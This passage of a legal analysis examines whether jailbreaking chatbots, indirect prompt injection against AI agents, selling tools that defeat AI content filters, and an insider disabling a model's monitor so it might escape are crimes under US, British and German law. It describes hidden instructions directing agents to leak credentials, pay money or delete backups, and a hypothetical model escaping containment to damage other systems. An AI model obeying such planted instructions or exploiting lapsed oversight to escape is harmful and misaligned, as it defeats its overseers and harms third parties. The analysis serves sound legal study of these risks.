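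The insider, who has full rights over the test environment, is probably not guilty of the access offence. Typing a command that switches off the monitor could still make him guilty of intentional damage, if a court accepts the broad meaning of damage and the prosecution proves that he had no permission. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or ten if he causes one of the listed harms. Loss includes the cost of responding to the offence, so a developer that spent several days checking whether anything had escaped could easily reach the $5,000 threshold.

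Small changes to the facts could make the charge fail. An engineer who ignores a pager or pulls out a cable transmits no command. If the insider honestly believed that his manager had approved the change, he would argue that he did not intend unauthorised damage. The wording does not make clear, however, whether the intention must extend to the lack of authorisation.

The biggest gap concerns damage the model does after the monitor is off. Suppose the model escapes and damages other companies' computers. The insider saw the risk but did not intend that damage, so the intentional-damage offence does not cover it. The reckless-damage offence does not cover it either, because he did not intentionally access any computer without authorisation. An outsider who broke into the same test environment and recklessly caused the same damage could face five years in prison.

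## Getting a model past its safeguards: hacking law and the law on digital locks

A customer who gets a hosted chatbot to produce something it should have refused has probably not committed a federal crime in the United States, though one law professor argues that she has. She logged in with her own account, sent only text and left the model unchanged. A prosecutor could try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), mainly its access offence, or section 1201 of the copyright statute, which protects the digital locks on films, games and software.

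Lawyers who write about this subject mostly use the term "prompt injection". The American lawyers Bush and Gray use it for text written to divert an AI system from its assigned job. The attacker can enter the text himself, which is a direct injection, or hide it in a filing, email or web page that somebody else will give the system to read, which is an indirect one. A jailbreak is a direct injection aimed at a model's safeguards, so a jailbreaker uses the system, whereas someone who hides text on a web page may never do so.

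### The argument that a jailbreak is hacking

The law professor Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that getting round a restriction written in code is access without authorisation, even if the user does it with a prompt. He reads the "gates-up-or-down" test in *Van Buren* as a test of whether a technological gate blocks the user. He argues that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly bypasses that code has gone through a closed gate.

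His law review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), treats the same conduct as exceeding authorised access, because the user reaches parts of the AI that its developers did not open to her. This argument fits an ordinary customer better, since nobody disputes that she had permission to log in.

Kilovaty relies on an analogy between jailbreaking and SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. The database may then reveal, change or delete restricted records. Orin Kerr regards this as unauthorised and illegal. The analogy answers the objection that a jailbreaker only types words into a box the provider offered her, because the SQL attacker does the same.

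The analogy between jailbreaking and SQL injection is weaker when it comes to the purpose of the text box. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, quotes Kerr, who condemns SQL injection because it is contrary to the intended function of the web browser and violates shared norms about the proper way to reach information on a server. A website's search form is meant to receive a name or a product number, so a command typed there is plainly out of place. But a chatbot's text box is meant to receive instructions, so it is harder to say that a jailbreaker who types an instruction the provider dislikes is using the box contrary to its purpose.

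Kilovaty also has to show that the user "obtains information". He argues that it makes little difference whether the information was already in a database or the model generated it. He is probably right about those two words, since the text came from the provider's computer. But the statutory definition of exceeding authorised access refers to obtaining or altering information "in the computer", which can arguably be read in two ways. A defence lawyer would say that an answer the model had not yet written was not in the computer when the user asked for it. The prosecution could reply that the knowledge behind the answer was already there, in the weights.

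Kilovaty accepts that a user may get past a restriction by accident, but thinks the wording and structure of some prompts would reveal what the user was trying to do. Intention would be easier to prove against someone who sends text that has no purpose except to defeat the refusal than against someone who rephrases an innocent question because she believes the model misunderstood it.

Kilovaty also has doubts about his own argument, and concedes that Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump" is difficult to apply to generative AI. He suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorisation that considers the user's state of mind and the nature of the content. The penalties are also a poor fit, because the maximum sentence depends partly on whether the information is worth more than $5,000. That rule treats dangerous malicious code and a harmless customer list alike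 if they are worth the same.

Kilovaty wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases, but the access offence doesn't distinguish between dangerous and trivial content. In one experiment he cites, researchers got a model to draft a social media post encouraging drunk driving. If bypassing the refusal is unauthorised access, obtaining that post is as much an offence as obtaining working malware, and only a prosecutor's decision not to charge protects the person who asked for it. The majority in *Van Buren* had a similar worry about everyday breaches of computer-use policies. Prosecutors can also use other laws against the worst of Kilovaty's examples, such as child sexual abuse material, whether or not the model had a safeguard.

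### Is a refusal a gate?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view and calls it "a stretch" to treat prompting past a refusal as hacking. The user has asked questions that the AI will answer, although its developer did not want it to, and has not bypassed an actual code restriction or faked a password. If she uses the answer to break into someone else's website, the break-in may violate the CFAA, but her use of the chatbot does not.

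Terms of service are unlikely to fill the gap. Before *Van Buren*, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in ways its terms forbade could violate the CFAA, depending on which federal appeals court had jurisdiction. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a much smaller risk. It reads *Van Buren* to mean that people with some access to a system are not liable for using it in ways its owner dislikes, though the court did not limit the test to technical restrictions. It also quotes Park and Albert's summary, which finds no violation if everything a researcher accesses on someone else's device is either public or available with valid credentials issued to her.

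On Park and Albert's test, the user is safe from liability unless the forbidden answer is a separate resource that her credentials do not cover. That may depend on whether her prompt overcame a trained refusal, got past a separate filter or reached another customer's stored files. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney therefore examine different types of prompt injection separately under the statute.

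A trained refusal is the safeguard least like a gate. The model produces refusals and answers with the same weights, so the forbidden answers are not kept in a separate area of the computer like Folder X in the *Van Buren* example. Refusals can also be inconsistent. A model may decline a question on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, and it would be strange if the customer committed a crime only on the day the model refused. A court applying the gate metaphor would want to know where the gate was and how a user could tell that it was down.

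A filter that runs as a separate program is a better candidate. Microsoft, for example, checks both the customer's request and the model's output on its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), only trusted customers it has approved can fully control the filtering. The provider can therefore point to a piece of code, a record of what it blocked and a class of people who had permission to go further. Even so, the filter restricts a kind of content rather than access to part of the computer, and *Van Buren* gives little guidance on whether that is enough.

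The case for liability is much stronger if a prompt retrieves another customer's files. Those files existed before the user asked, and they were in an area her account did not give her access to. It should not matter that she got them by writing a prompt instead of stealing a password. Kilovaty's argument seems right for this kind of prompt injection, but the user in the test situation only got the model to write something new.

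The CFAA's damage offence is no easier to apply to her. Her right to use the service would be no defence, but the offence requires that her prompt cause damage, and a jailbreak changes only the course of one conversation. The model still gives other customers the same refusals, and the provider has nothing to repair.

The modifier, who removes the refusals from a downloaded model, is even further from hacking. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* finds a hacking charge hard to support here too, because the provider has already given him access to the entire model. He also works on his own computer, which he is authorised to access. Any case against him would have to rest on the licence that came with the weights, and a breach of that licence is ordinarily a matter for a civil court.

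### Instructions hidden in other people's content

Indirect prompt injection is dangerous mainly because of AI agents, which can read a web page or an inbox and act on what they find. Khanna mentions that security researchers have found hidden instructions directing agents to leak credentials, make a $5,000 payment or delete backups. Whoever plants the instructions does not need an account with the AI provider or any contact with the victim's computer.

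Khanna tests this conduct against three CFAA offences. On the access offence, he argues that the attacker never accesses the system, and that the agent that does has permission and cannot form the intention the statute requires. Under *Van Buren*, nobody goes through a closed gate, since the attacker puts the text in his own content and the agent reads it with valid credentials. The computer-fraud offence in section 1030(a)(4) also requires unauthorised access, so it has the same gap even if the attacker gets the money. On the intentional-damage offence, he asks whether natural language is a "program, information, code, or command", and whether the attacker "causes" a transmission when the agent decides for itself what to do.

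Part of this gap is probably smaller than he suggests. The word "information" easily includes an English sentence, and one telling an agent to delete files is also a command in the everyday sense. If the agent then deletes a company's backups, the attacker intended that damage and had no permission to cause it. The damage offence does not require the attacker to have accessed anything, so it fits this case better than it fits a jailbreak.

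Section 2 of Title 18, which Khanna does not discuss, may solve the access problem. It makes a person liable as a principal if he wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if he performed it himself. Prosecutors could argue that someone who makes an agent fetch confidential files should be treated like someone who fetches them himself. The Ninth Circuit's view in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that an AI assistant is a tool gives this argument some support, though in that case the tool was doing what its user wanted. A court would have to accept that an outsider can take over another person's tool and become responsible for what it accesses.

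Khanna would amend the definition of exceeding authorised access to cover making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. He would also give companies that deploy agents a civil duty to take reasonable precautions. His model is the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which the agency had accused of failing to protect customers against SQL injection. The amendment could go too far, because it might cover a shop that writes persuasive product descriptions to influence shopping agents, perhaps in ways their users would not welcome. A legislature would presumably not want to treat that as hacking.

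Courts can punish some uses of hidden instructions without a computer-crime statute. The law firm Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes how a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers on 12 May 2026 for putting text in a petition that was invisible to human readers but readable by the court's AI system. The firm calls this the first reported judicial sanction for prompt injection in litigation. The court was protecting its own proceedings, so the decision is little help to a company whose AI agent has read an email containing malicious instructions.

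### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 concerns the lock on a copyrighted work, so applying it does not require deciding who may enter a computer. Congress added it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) describes a general ban on circumventing any "technological measure" that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The encryption on a film disc is an example of such a measure.

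To circumvent a measure means to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority, which is very close to what tampering means for an AI system. A measure "effectively controls access" if its ordinary operation requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. "Effectively" therefore refers to how the lock works, not how strong it is, so a user could not escape liability just by showing that a safeguard was easy to defeat.

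A password or an access key clearly meets this definition, but a trained refusal does not, because an authorised customer usually has nothing to apply to get past it. A filter that the provider will relax for approved customers falls in between.

There must also be a copyrighted work behind the lock. The provider's software is one, but a jailbreaker cannot read or copy it. She gets only an answer, and the provider may have no copyright in machine-written text. Copyright in the weights is also doubtful, because a computer calculated them and American copyright law requires human authorship. Even if the weights qualify, she was already entitled to use the model, and her prompt does not give her a copy of it.

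The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, made the link to copyright explicit in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage-door openers that contained copyrighted software. Skylink sold a universal remote control that could operate them, and Chamberlain claimed that the remote circumvented its access control. The court rejected the claim, holding that section 1201 prohibits only forms of access that bear a reasonable relationship to the protections copyright law otherwise gives. A homeowner does not infringe copyright by opening her own garage. On this reasoning, a chatbot provider would probably lose if it was concerned only with preventing dangerous answers and not with copying.

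The Ninth Circuit refused to require that link in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute about a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft*. The court treated Blizzard's cheat-detection software as a control on access to the live game, even though players had lawful copies of the game on their computers. This is the more useful precedent for AI companies in California, since cheat detection resembles a safety filter. But Blizzard held copyright in the live game's visual and audio elements, and an AI company has no obvious copyright in its model's answer to a forbidden question.

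Section 1201 separately prohibits making, importing, providing or offering technology that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for circumvention. The owner need not show that a customer used the tool. The CFAA has an offence of trafficking in passwords and similar information, but no general offence of selling tools. The section 1201 ban could therefore matter a good deal to a developer when someone else charges a fee to defeat its safeguards.

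Most violations of section 1201 lead only to civil claims. A violation becomes a crime under section 1204 if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity and earns nothing from it would not commit a crime under this law, even if the chatbot's refusal counted as a lock, though someone who sold her the means to do it might.

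### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, acting on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. These exemptions do not apply to the trafficking ban. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that it would also have covered sharing the findings and techniques. Opponents replied that the petitioners had not met their burden of proof, including the burden of showing that the research would not infringe copyright.

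The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she acknowledged the importance of trustworthy AI but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. She attributed the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms", not to section 1201. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, disagreed, saying it would support an AI exemption modelled on the existing one for security research. The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation in full, and the rule took effect on 28 October 2024.

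Both sides can use the refusal. A prosecutor could say that researchers asked for permission to bypass AI safeguards and did not get it. But Perlmutter did not find that jailbreaking violates section 1201. Her reason suggests something nearer the opposite, because she reasoned that an exemption would change little when a platform can suspend a researcher's account with or without the copyright statute. Researchers still have no official answer to their most important question, whether they ever needed an exemption. Each set of exemptions lasts three years, according to National Law Review, so the next is due in October 2027.

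### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft has invoked both statutes against people who allegedly sold a way past AI safeguards. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on the Azure OpenAI Service. An API key is a long random string that identifies a paying customer's software to the service. Microsoft alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 stole keys from several customers and built software that let others use them. The result was thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

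Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often for payment; and users, who made the images. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let the company seize a website central to the operation. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The company said it was preparing criminal referrals.

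The claims rest mostly on the stolen keys.

| Claim | Role of the stolen keys | Role of the defeated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, unauthorised access causing damage and loss | The whole basis for saying that access was unauthorised | None |
| Section 1201, circumvention | The key system is the main lock | One sentence about the content filters |
| Section 1201, trafficking | The tools let others in with stolen keys | Relevant only if the filters also control access to a copyrighted work |
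| Racketeering, based on wire fraud and access-device fraud | Theft and use of the keys at customers' expense | Very little |
| Trespass to Microsoft's computers and interference with its contracts | Unauthorised use of the service and of customers' funds | Very little |
| False designation of origin, a trademark claim | Indirect | Indirect; the claim concerns Microsoft's trademark in the images' metadata |

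Microsoft bases its CFAA claim on the fact that its computers are not open to every internet user and that customers must authenticate themselves. It does not rely on the filters. The claim even includes three users who, according to Microsoft, got into its systems but did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules. They are in the same position as someone who uses a stolen password to read harmless files, and they cannot rely on *Van Buren*.

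The circumvention claim goes a little further. Microsoft describes its key system in words that closely follow the statutory definition of an effective access control. It then adds that the defendants circumvented "the normal operation" of its content filters and so reached portions of its software otherwise closed to them. The claim needs a copyrighted work, so Microsoft says that its filtering models reflect "a multitude of nuanced artistic and safety considerations". This is ingenious, but a person who gets past a filter obtains a forbidden image, and Microsoft does not explain which portions of the software he reached that a customer with an ordinary request would not have reached.

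Microsoft seeks either its actual losses or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. At that minimum count, the statutory damages would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft makes the same demand for trafficking.

As far as Microsoft's account shows, the court has not decided whether defeating a filter is circumvention. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list of its operations, records a court order to seize the domains that the group used to sell access. The list reports arrests or prison sentences for two other operations, but the Storm-2139 entry mentions no arrest, charge or final judgment. The preliminary orders show that a company can shut down a service of this kind quickly. They do not decide the merits of each claim, and the theft of the keys alone gave the court a conventional reason to act.

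If the group had instead paid for its own accounts and sold the same means of defeating the filters, the CFAA claim would have no basis unless a court accepted Kilovaty's argument. Most of the fraud case would also be gone, because the defendants would not have taken customers' keys or money. Microsoft could close the accounts and sue for breach of contract, since its customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations. Prosecutors would probably charge the sellers under the trafficking ban, because they acted for money, but would have to persuade a court that a safety filter controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1204 would not cover a customer who bought the tool for her own amusement.

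## Britain and continental Europe: lack of authority, or breaking a security measure

Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a British prosecutor must show that the defendant lacked permission from someone entitled to give it and knew that she lacked it, but not that she got past a barrier. A European Union directive obliges member states to punish unauthorised access, but the obligation applies only if the person also broke a security measure. The British approach deals with insiders much better than American law does, but it may also criminalise a user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal. The continental approach protects that user better, although the German courts have accepted a very weak safeguard as a security measure.

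### Permission under the British Act

Michael Colvin, the MP who sponsored the Computer Misuse Bill, told the House of Commons in February 1990 that it was meant to safeguard the integrity, or "trustworthiness", of computers, not to protect the information inside them (Hansard 1990). Parliament has since enlarged the Act, which now has five main offences.

| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
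|---|---|---|---|
| 1, access | Making a computer perform any function, in order to get unauthorised access to a program or data | Intention to get access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 2, access for a further crime | The section 1 offence | Also an intention to commit or assist a serious offence | 5 years |
| 3, impairment | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intention or recklessness about impairing something | 10 years |
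| 3ZA, serious damage | An unauthorised act that causes serious damage or a significant risk of it | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intention or recklessness about the damage | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
| 3A, tools | Making, supplying or obtaining an article for use in an offence under section 1, 3 or 3ZA | Intention that someone use it that way; for a supplier, belief that this is likely | 2 years |

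The section 1 offence can be complete even if the person never gains access. Typing a stolen password, for example, makes the computer perform a function whether or not the login succeeds. Section 17 also defines access broadly. A person secures access to a program or data by altering, erasing, copying, moving or using it, or by having the computer output it.

Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from someone who is. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, interpreted those words in *Allison* on 5 August 1999. The United States wanted to extradite a man for conspiring with a credit analyst at American Express. According to SCL's *RE Allison* (1999), the charges included conspiracy to secure unauthorised access to the company's computer system. The analyst's job gave her access to the customer accounts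 assigned to her, but she had opened others.

The lower court had found no unauthorised access, because she had authority to view data of that kind. The Lords disagreed, because the Act refers to kinds of access, such as reading or altering, and not to kinds of data. XpertHR's *Computer misuse* explains that, under this ruling, permission to open one piece of data is not permission to open another piece of the same kind. An employee can therefore commit the offence without being a hacker in the ordinary sense.

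The lower court's mistake came from *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another*, a 1997 case about two police officers who had operators search the police national computer for private reasons. The judges thought the Act was aimed at people who break into systems, and that the officers were entitled to "control access". The Lords rejected this reading, but thought the acquittal itself could be defended because the operators who ran the searches had stayed within their own authority. *Allison* therefore settles the position of an employee who opens a file they are not authorised to see, but is less clear about one who opens an authorised file for an improper purpose. In the United States, *Van Buren* protects the second employee.

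Administrators are a harder case than credit analysts because their passwords give them access to nearly everything. The Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Regina v Stanford* (2006), under a statute on the interception of communications. That statute excused a person with a right to control the system, and the court held that "control" meant the right to authorise or forbid its use. It reasoned that anyone with a general right of access could otherwise look at whatever he wished, which would undermine the statute. The decision does not bind a court applying the 1990 Act, but the wording of section 17 is close enough to make it persuasive. An administrator's technical ability to do something is poor evidence that he was entitled to decide whether to do it.

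### Lennon and implied consent

Computer owners rarely spell out everything they permit. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court considered the case of a 16-year-old whom an insurance company had dismissed after three months. He downloaded a program that sent emails until somebody stopped it, and aimed it at the company's servers. Most of the messages claimed to come from the human resources manager. The judgment mentions both half a million emails and an estimate of about five million.

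The trial judge found no case to answer because the company had set up its servers to receive emails and so, in his view, had consented to each one. The High Court reversed that decision. Mr Justice Jack accepted that an owner ordinarily consents to receiving emails, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path to the front door. But the householder does not consent to a burglar on the path, or to someone choking the letter box with rubbish. Jack declined to define the exact limits of the consent, because it plainly did not cover messages sent to interrupt the system.

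He also suggested testing what Lennon knew by considering what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company for permission to start the program. For an AI developer's staff, this test would make workplace habits about as important as they are under the American *Thomas* decision. But an administrator whose managers had refused the same request the previous week could hardly claim that he expected them to agree.

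Lord Justice Keene agreed with the result but was more cautious. He distinguished between emails that the recipient merely does not want, which an owner may have accepted by leaving the server open, and emails that overwhelm it. Harm to the system is important to his view of how far implied consent extends, while Jack's view depends more on the sender's purpose. The judges did not have to choose between these views because Lennon's emails were both malicious and harmful.

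### When the system still runs perfectly

Parliament later replaced the offence that prosecutors had used against Lennon, which required an unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. The present section 3 covers "any unauthorised act in relation to a computer". The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must intend to produce one of three effects or be reckless about producing it:

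- impairing the operation of any computer;
- preventing or hindering access to a program or data;
- impairing the operation of a program or the reliability of data.

The effect can be temporary, and it need not happen at all, because the prosecution has to prove only the act and the state of mind.

Authorisation is also narrower under section 3 than under section 1. Section 17(8) makes an act unauthorised unless the person is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether "the act" may be done, or has consent from someone who is. Under section 1, the insider could argue that his employer had agreed to access of the relevant kind, since administrators routinely change settings. That argument is weaker under section 3, which requires permission for the act itself. If the developer allows only a safety manager to decide whether to switch off monitoring, an administrator is not entitled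 to make that decision, even if he is responsible for the computer.

Switching off the monitor fits the rest of section 3 fairly easily, because stopping a program plainly impairs its operation. It also denies the security team access to the data the monitor would have shown them. The insider intends both effects whatever his motive, and the American dispute over whether damage requires harm does not arise. Pulling out a cable also counts as an act in relation to a computer, though ignoring a pager probably does not.

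Opening a blocked network connection is much harder to classify, as it is under the American damage offence. In ordinary English, it would be odd to call a test environment "impaired" because it can now do one more thing.

The prosecution's best argument is that the court should look at one component instead of the whole system. Under section 17, a program includes part of a program. If the insider disables the firewall, the software that blocks connections, he has impaired the operation of that program even though everything else works. But if he changes one of its rules, the firewall still works, and it permits the connection because someone with a valid password configured it to. It would be strange for a conviction to depend on which method he chose, when the danger is the same.

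Another possible argument comes from *Zezev* (2002), which Jack discusses in *Lennon*. A man was accused of placing an email in a company's system that falsely appeared to come from somebody else, and the court held that this impaired the reliability of the data. The system had processed the email correctly, but people reading it would be misled. An insider who opens a sealed environment but leaves the security records showing it as sealed has arguably done the same. This argument fails if the software records the change accurately.

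Colvin's description of the Act as protecting the trustworthiness of computers also gives the prosecution some support. A sealed environment with an unknown way out is less trustworthy, even if it runs well. But Parliament chose the word "impair", and a court should hesitate to extend an offence with a ten-year maximum sentence to cover a change that damages nothing.

The insider could still be guilty because of the risk to other companies' systems. Section 3 refers to impairing "any computer", and his recklessness need not relate to a particular one. The prosecution could therefore argue that he knew the model might get out and disrupt those systems, and that he unreasonably took that risk. American law has no equivalent for an insider who is reckless about what happens elsewhere. His lawyer would reply that section 3 requires recklessness about what "the act" will do, and that the model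 would cause the disruption. Section 3 doesn't settle that point, but the more serious offence in section 3ZA largely does.

### Serious damage and the supply of tools

Section 3ZA, in force since May 2015, is the closest existing British offence to a law against endangering the public through AI. It applies if an unauthorised act "causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage of a material kind". The damage may be to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or its national security. Human welfare includes life and health, supplies of money, food, water, energy and fuel, and communications, transport and health services.

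The act need not cause the damage directly, or be its only or main cause. This answers the argument that the model did the harm by itself, because an insider who helped the model escape can be a cause without being the main one. The maximum sentence is 14 years, rising to life if the act causes or significantly risks serious damage to national security, or to human welfare in the form of death, illness or injury. The maximum therefore depends on the danger, whereas danger hardly affects the maximum sentence under the American access offence.

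The prosecution could find it difficult to prove that the risk was significant if the model stayed where it was. The developer's documents might supply the evidence. Test results showing that the model could attack a power grid would help to prove the risk and, if the insider had read them, his awareness of it. If he had switched off the monitor on an ordinary chatbot, the charge would probably fail. The mental element also concerns the damage itself, so carelessness about the rules is not enough.

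The offence can cover acts committed outside Britain. A sufficient link to Britain exists if the person was there when he acted, if the computer was there, or if the act caused or significantly risked serious damage there. An administrator in California whose model endangers British hospitals could therefore fall within the offence, although Britain would first need to bring him before a court.

Section 3A covers people who supply articles for use in the main offences. An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so a text file of prompts could qualify. Selling such a file would be an offence only if the seller intended buyers to use it to commit one of those offences, or believed that they were likely to. The seller's liability therefore depends on whether a jailbreak is itself an offence. The same section worries security researchers who publish their tools, and campaigners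 want Parliament to give researchers a statutory defence.

These offences are so broad that much depends on prosecutors' discretion. An engineer who knowingly skips an approval to run a quick repair may satisfy every element of section 3. The CPS's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, treats the public interest as a separate consideration, and she may avoid prosecution for that reason.

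### What the directive and the treaties require

The British and continental approaches both comply with the main international treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001. Britain, Germany and the United States have all joined it. The convention obliges states to create certain offences but lets them add conditions, such as requiring that the offender broke a security measure. The EU's Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems covers the same conduct but makes that condition part of the minimum offence.

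| Conduct, if intentional and without right | Conditions a state may add under the Budapest Convention | Minimum offence under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a computer system | Article 2: a broken security measure, a dishonest intention, or a system connected to another | Article 3: access by infringing a security measure |
| Interception of non-public transmissions | Article 3: a dishonest intention, or a system connected to another | Article 6: interception by technical means |
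| Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Article 4: serious harm | Article 5: also covers making data inaccessible |
| Hindering the functioning of a system | Article 5: none, but the hindrance must be serious | Article 4: serious hindrance or interruption |
| Making or supplying tools | Article 6: a state may opt out, except for supplying passwords and access codes | Article 7: requires an intention that someone use the tool for one of the other offences |

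The directive sets minimum rules, so countries may criminalise more than it requires. Britain was still an EU member in 2013 and amended its Computer Misuse Act to comply, but it never made breaking a security measure a requirement of the section 1 offence.

Countries need not punish "minor" cases under any of these articles. According to the directive's preamble, a case may be minor if the damage, or the risk to public or private interests, is insignificant. The danger an act creates can therefore affect whether a country must punish it, even though the directive has no endangerment offence like section 3ZA. Switching off the monitoring of an idle chatbot for ten minutes might count as minor, but doing the same to a model capable of attacking other computers probably would not.

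The preamble also says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access counts as unauthorised. This is nearly the opposite of treating a website's terms as the limit of its owner's consent. A preamble guides interpretation and creates no defence by itself, but a customer accused over a jailbreak could cite it.

The tools offence is narrower than the British one. Article 7 covers passwords, access codes and computer programs designed or adapted primarily for committing the listed offences, and the supplier must intend that somebody use them to commit one of those offences. A supplier who only believes that misuse is likely does not commit the minimum offence. A list of prompts in plain English may not count as a computer program.

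A country could join the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime and still choose either approach, because the convention's article on illegal access allows the same conditions as the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted the newer convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

### Section 202a and the Modern Solution case

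Germany's offence of unauthorised access to data requires breaking a security measure. Section 202a of the Criminal Code, which KriPoZ's *Anlage 2 Synopse* (2024) sets out, applies to a person who without authority gets access to data, for himself or someone else, by overcoming the protection against access. The data must not be intended for him and must be "specially secured" against unauthorised access. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

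Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2020), held that data are specially secured if precautions exclude access or make it more than insignificantly harder. The case concerned a password-protected workstation and administrator rights. The standard is low, and a prosecution over an online shopping database tested how little protection is enough to meet it.

Modern Solution, a German company, made software that connected small online shops to large retail platforms. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that the company kept the details of about 700,000 shoppers in one database. The database password was the same for every customer and was stored unencrypted in the software, which anybody could download from the internet. A freelance programmer found the password while investigating a fault for one of the company's customers. He connected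 to the database, saw other people's data and took screenshots. After he reported the weakness and helped to publicise it, the company reported him to the police, who searched his home in October 2021.

The local court in Jülich refused to hear the case in 2023 because the company had not effectively protected the data. The regional court in Aachen overruled it, reasoning that a password is enough protection and that a person could find this one only by decompiling the software (turning it back into readable code). The programmer said he had opened the file in a text editor, and at the trial in January 2024 the prosecution could not prove otherwise. The judge still fined him 3,000 euros, holding that protection is sufficient if it is "not easy for everyone" to get around.

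The regional court dismissed his appeal in November 2024. It said he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised he was looking at other people's data. The higher regional court in Cologne found no legal error on 3 July 2025. On 15 September the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint, without giving reasons, and the conviction is final.

In Scherschel's account of *Modern Solution*, experts object that a standard password stored in plain text is a security gap, not special security. They are surely right about the engineering, but the courts treated the password partly as a sign that the data were off limits, and a weak password can still be such a sign. On that reading, requiring a security measure does little to separate criminals from people who find a mistake, which was one of the attractions of the requirement. In 2024 the German justice ministry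 (BMJ) proposed separating legitimate security research from criminal hacking and raising the penalties for serious cases, such as attacks that endanger critical infrastructure. The proposal had apparently made no progress by the time the programmer went to the Constitutional Court.

### The intruder, the insider and the user

The intruder, who copies an unreleased model with stolen credentials, is guilty under both approaches. In Britain she has committed the section 1 offence, which carries a maximum sentence of only two years, consistent with Colvin's view that the Act protects computers and not their contents. If she took the weights to blackmail the developer, section 2 raises the maximum to five years. Section 3ZA could apply if the copying itself created a significant risk of serious damage, for example because she meant to give a dangerous model to a hostile state. In Germany, the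 weights were not intended for her and were protected by an employee's secret password, which is certainly adequate protection if a password that anybody could download is.

Asking whether someone broke a security measure works poorly as a test for the insider, who has full rights but no approval. He logs in with his own password to an environment he is supposed to manage, so he overcomes no protection against access and obtains no data intended for somebody else. Section 202a therefore does not fit his conduct. Opening the blocked connection does defeat a security measure, but that measure contained the model, whereas the offence concerns protection against people gaining access.

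German prosecutors would instead use section 303a, which applies to anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses or alters data, or makes it unusable. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The blocked connection fits this offence more easily than the British one, because changing a firewall rule alters data and a court need not decide whether the change made the system worse. If the insider significantly disrupts data processing that is essential to a business, the computer-sabotage offence in section 303b carries up to five years. A prosecutor could argue that monitoring is data processing of that kind.

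British law has the advantage over German law if the model then escapes and damages other people's systems. Germany's section 303b requires the disruption to be intentional. German courts treat a person as intending a result if he foresees it as possible and accepts it, but not if he confidently trusts that it will not happen. An insider who saw the risk but trusted that the model would do no damage could therefore avoid liability for the damage in Germany, whereas in Britain his awareness of an unreasonable risk would make him reckless.

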